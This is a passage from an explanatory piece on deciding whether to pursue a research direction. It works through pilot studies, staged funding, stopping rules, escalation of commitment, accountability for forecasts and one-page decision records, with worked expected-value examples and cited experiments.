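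−5 + 0.24 × 100 − 0.52 × 40 = −1.8

If only 20% of poor directions pass, she pays for the project 38% of the time:

−5 + 0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 40 = +3.8

Running the weak pilot is better than committing at once but worse than declining, while the sharp pilot makes the direction worth trying. Both pilots let through the same number of good directions, so the whole difference comes from the 14 more poor directions in every 100 that the sharp pilot stops, each of which would have lost 40.

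An adviser's yes raised her starting estimate to 44% when there was an even chance that the adviser's skill carried over to research directions, and to 63% when that was certain.

| Her estimate before the pilot | Commit at once | Weak pilot first | Sharp pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | −8.2 | −1.8 |
| 30% | −10 | −1.8 | +3.8 |
| 44% | +4 | +7.2 | +11.6 |
| 63% | +23 | +19.3 | +22.3 |

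At 20% she should decline, and at 63% she should commit without paying for either pilot. A pilot is most useful near the 40% break-even point, where its result is most likely to change what she does. So an adviser she only partly trusts can still help by telling her which directions are worth piloting.

### Staging the work itself

The first steps of a project can do the job of a pilot at no extra cost. The researcher will know after six months whether the instrument works (80% likely) and, if it does, after a year whether the signal is strong enough (60% likely). If each half-year costs 10 and she stops as soon as either one fails, the expected value is

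0.3 × 100 − 10 − 0.8 × 10 − 0.48 × 20 = +2.4

This direction was worth −10 when she had to commit to both years. Her chance of success is still 30%, but the expected cost has fallen from 40 to 27.6.

It also helps to choose expenses she can undo. Suppose 10 of the 40 is the price of the instrument, which she can't resell. If she buys it on the first day, the staged plan is worth −0.7. Renting it for 3 per half-year would cost 12 over the full two years, but it raises the plan's value to +1.0 because she can return the instrument if the work ends early.

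Investors often fund new companies in stages too. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that it can be almost impossible to know whether a technology or business model will succeed before someone invests in it. Public funders usually make a grant and then leave the project alone, but the US energy research agency ARPA-E lets its staff end, shrink or extend projects already under way.

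*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found in the agency's internal data that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut produced fewer short-term results than others that ended up about the same size. We would expect this if staff cut the weaker projects, though the cuts may also have disrupted the work.

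### Stopping rules

The expected value of +2.4 depends on the researcher stopping if the instrument works but the signal is too weak, which has a 32% chance of happening. If she carries on half the time in that case, spending another 20 on a plan that can't succeed, the expected value falls to −0.8 and she should not have started.

Psychologists use the term *escalation of commitment* for continuing to invest in something that is going badly. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 students to divide research money between two divisions of an imaginary company, one of which had already received an investment. Students gave that division the most money when they had made the earlier investment themselves and it had turned out badly.

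This result has not replicated well. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people, who had $20 million to divide.

| | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| They made the first investment | $11.5 million | $8.4 million |
| Someone else made it | $9.0 million | $7.0 million |

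In one replication, people gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, but they gave less after bad results, regardless of who had chosen it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a second, in which 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a third, which had mixed results.

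The evidence is stronger in other experiments, which vary how much money people have already spent. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 of them and found a large effect. So past spending seems to influence people, even if bad news doesn't make them invest more.

Quitting can also damage a person's reputation. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 people and found that participants put more trust in decision makers who escalated their commitment. In related experiments, Umphres (2020) found that people also rated these decision makers as more competent, warm and confident, but only when the decision makers had already invested something. A researcher who abandons a research direction after a year may therefore look unreliable to her colleagues, even if she is right to stop.

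A *stopping rule* sets in advance which result will end the work, so stopping looks like part of the plan. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people out of losing projects and found that setting a minimum target beforehand was among the most effective. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did judging people by how they made their decisions, although two later experiments failed to reproduce that last effect.

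Dhanda and colleagues found that people who chose a project were more generous to it, which is a reason to let someone else apply the rule. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this separation of roles in a working organisation and found that it reduced escalation under some conditions.

The adviser might not be the right person to apply it, because they also have a stake in the original recommendation. A language model may not be neutral either. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini normally moved money away from a failing division, but gave that division 69% of the money on average when told to play an executive who had championed it for decades.

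The best evidence that people can learn to stop comes from new companies. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision‐making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials, with 759 firms, that taught some founders to treat their business ideas as theories to test. These founders were more likely than the others to give up on an idea. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, they were also more likely to change course once or twice, and less likely to do so more than twice or not at all. Their firms earned about €6,500 more on average, though revenues varied widely and many firms had none.

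A good stopping rule includes only the costs still to come. The researcher needed a 40% chance of success to start, but with one year left she has only 20 still to pay, so a 20% chance is enough to continue. If the signal turns out to be ambiguous and she puts her chances at 25%, she should continue, even though she would never have started at those odds and an observer might mistake her decision for escalation.

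### Several directions or the best one

A funder can also spread money over several directions. Three independent directions, each with a 30% chance of success, will produce at least one success 66% of the time. If all three depend on one assumption that has a 40% chance of being true, and each has a 75% chance of success if it is true, the chance of at least one success drops to 39%.

Splitting money between two directions produces more successes on average only if the second direction adds more than the extra money would add to the first. Suppose a funder has 80 to spend, and the best direction has a 50% chance of success if it gets 40 and a 60% chance if it gets all 80. If a second direction would have a 42% chance with the other 40, it adds more than those 10 percentage points, so the funder should support both. If it would have only a 5% chance, the funder should give all the money to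 the first.

The case for spreading funds across several directions is stronger when the adviser's judgement is weak. With a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and value, the best-rated of ten directions succeeds about 41% of the time and the second-best about 37%, so a funder loses little by including the second. At 0.74, the correlation the best model reached in the crowdfunding tournament, the success rates are 78% and 61%.

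Spreading funding across several directions also matters more when most of the value comes from rare successes. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf's *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* describes new ventures this way, with most failing completely and a few doing extremely well. A direction that costs 40 and has a 5% chance of a result worth 1,000 is a good bet, with an expected value of +10. But a funder who backs only one such direction will probably get nothing, while backing twenty gives a 64% chance of at least one success.

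The researcher can't divide her two years between projects that each need all of her time. But she can spread her pilots. If a direction fails the sharp pilot, which happens 62% of the time, she can test another one like it. The possibility of a second try raises her expected value from 3.8 to

3.8 + 0.62 × 3.8 ≈ 6.2

### Process and outcome accountability

She may have to answer to a funder for her decision long before the outcome is known. The funder can judge how she reached the decision, which psychologists call *process accountability*, or judge only the result, which they call *outcome accountability*. Since a single outcome is weak evidence and arrives late, judging the process seems natural.

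However, people held accountable for outcomes made better forecasts in a large experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, used a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Over ten months, participants answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The main comparison covered 1,850 people, all with the same 90-minute training.

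One group received scores for accuracy. A second received scores for process. Half of each process score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on the forecaster's written explanations, as rated by other forecasters. A third group received both kinds of score.

| Scored on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
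|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Chang and colleagues add up the errors for every possible answer, so their scores for yes-or-no questions are twice what they would be on the scale used so far. The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew during the tournament, though it was small for individual forecasters. The process group's explanations were the most persuasive, but readers who changed their forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group wrote the explanation. A funder who judges an adviser's reasoning may likewise get advice that is more convincing but no more accurate.

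These forecasters learned the result of a question about three times a month, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would persist with less feedback. The researcher's adviser has seen 20 outcomes in ten years. The dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) found that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on tasks where chance plays a large part, and sometimes made it worse.

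The researcher's funder can still use both kinds of score, since the group that received both did almost as well as the accuracy group. The adviser's predictions about the instrument and the signal will resolve within a year, so the funder can score those on accuracy. The last prediction is about whether the answer will prove valuable, and the funder can judge only the reasoning behind it.

### When procedure becomes ritual

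People held accountable for their procedure may learn to follow it without thinking. In every group in the tournament, forecasters who reported using the training guidelines were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Perhaps a guideline helps more when people choose it because it suits the question than when they want credit for using it.

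In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) write that people in a changing environment can err by following the rules too closely or by straying too far from them. If the instrument is delivered four months late, the researcher would be following the rules too closely if she ended the project because she had missed a date. She would be straying too far if she excused every disappointing result as she would the late delivery.

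Organisations can copy the outward form of a method without doing what makes it work. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the first acting leader of ARPA-H, a US health research agency, describes worrying that ARPA-H would do the same with the successful agencies it imitated. The essay argues that people need to be able to understand when and why the model fails.

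A funder can check whether the procedure has become a ritual by counting how often it changes a decision. The weak pilot should stop about 48 directions in every 100. If a funder's last twenty pilots all led to full projects, either the directions were exceptionally good or nobody was willing to reject one.

### A decision record

The researcher can put most of this into practice by writing one page before she starts. Hers might look like this.

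| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, 4 January 2027 | Start the new direction, with reviews after six months and a year |
| Probability of success | 30%: the instrument works (80%), the signal is then strong enough (60%), and the answer then proves valuable (62.5%) |
| Meaning of success | By January 2032, at least two other groups rely on the result in their own work |
| Reasons | The new instrument should detect a signal that older ones missed, and the signal could settle an open question |
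| Rejected alternatives | A shared dataset, because another group is a year ahead; the present line of work, because few open questions remain |
| Early signs | By 1 July 2027, the instrument detects a known test sample. By 4 January 2028, the signal is at least five times as strong as the noise |
| Result that would end the work | Either test fails. A colleague with no stake in the project reads the results |
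| Adviser's exact words | "I'd try it, at about 30%. I'm fairly sure of the instrument, less sure that anyone will care about the answer. If the signal is too weak, stop." |

The adviser's exact words guard against hindsight bias. The rejected alternatives let the decision-maker check her choice if someone else pursues one of them. The dated early signs will let her score two of the adviser's predictions within a year.

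She can change the record when circumstances change, but she should add a dated note with her reason and keep the original entry. She can postpone the test if the instrument arrives late, but she shouldn't redefine the test sample so that a failed instrument passes.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such records improve research decisions. The trials with founders are the closest evidence, but they tested a whole course of training.

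### Directions that mature slowly

Staged funding can starve directions that take a long time to show results. Suppose a slow direction has a 30% chance of a success worth 200, and the work again costs 40. Committing at once is worth +20. A funder instead pays 5 for a first-year pilot, which only 40% of good slow directions and 20% of poor ones pass, and stops everything that fails. The expected value is then

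−5 + 0.12 × 200 − 0.26 × 40 = +8.6

The funder has lost more than half the value by rejecting 18 of every 30 good directions. A direction that fails this pilot still has a 24% chance of success, so it is worth about 49, more than the 40 it costs. The funder should go ahead whatever the pilot's result, so there is no reason to pay for the pilot.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf similarly argue that, for investors, the costs of experimenting in stages can change which innovations get money as well as how many. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues studied the ARPA approach of actively managing projects and think it suits research with a defined mission on early-stage technologies. A project to build a better battery has obvious intermediate targets, but a new branch of mathematics may have none for years.

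Before the work starts, a funder can estimate when a good direction would first look different from a poor one and schedule the first review for that point. Reviewers can also distinguish evidence against a direction from a lack of results. A broken instrument is a reason to stop in month six, but a lack of citations at that point means almost nothing. When the evidence is unclear, the funder can shrink a project instead of ending it, so that the team keeps its equipment and skills until the next review.

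Some directions won't have useful early signs. A funder can reserve a fixed share of its budget, say 20%, to give these directions long grants with no early review of results. Applicants will have a reason to call their work slow to avoid review, but with a fixed share, they at least compete for the long grants with one another and not with projects that have agreed to early tests. The funder can also extend a few randomly chosen projects that failed their first review, to estimate how many good directions its reviews are stopping.
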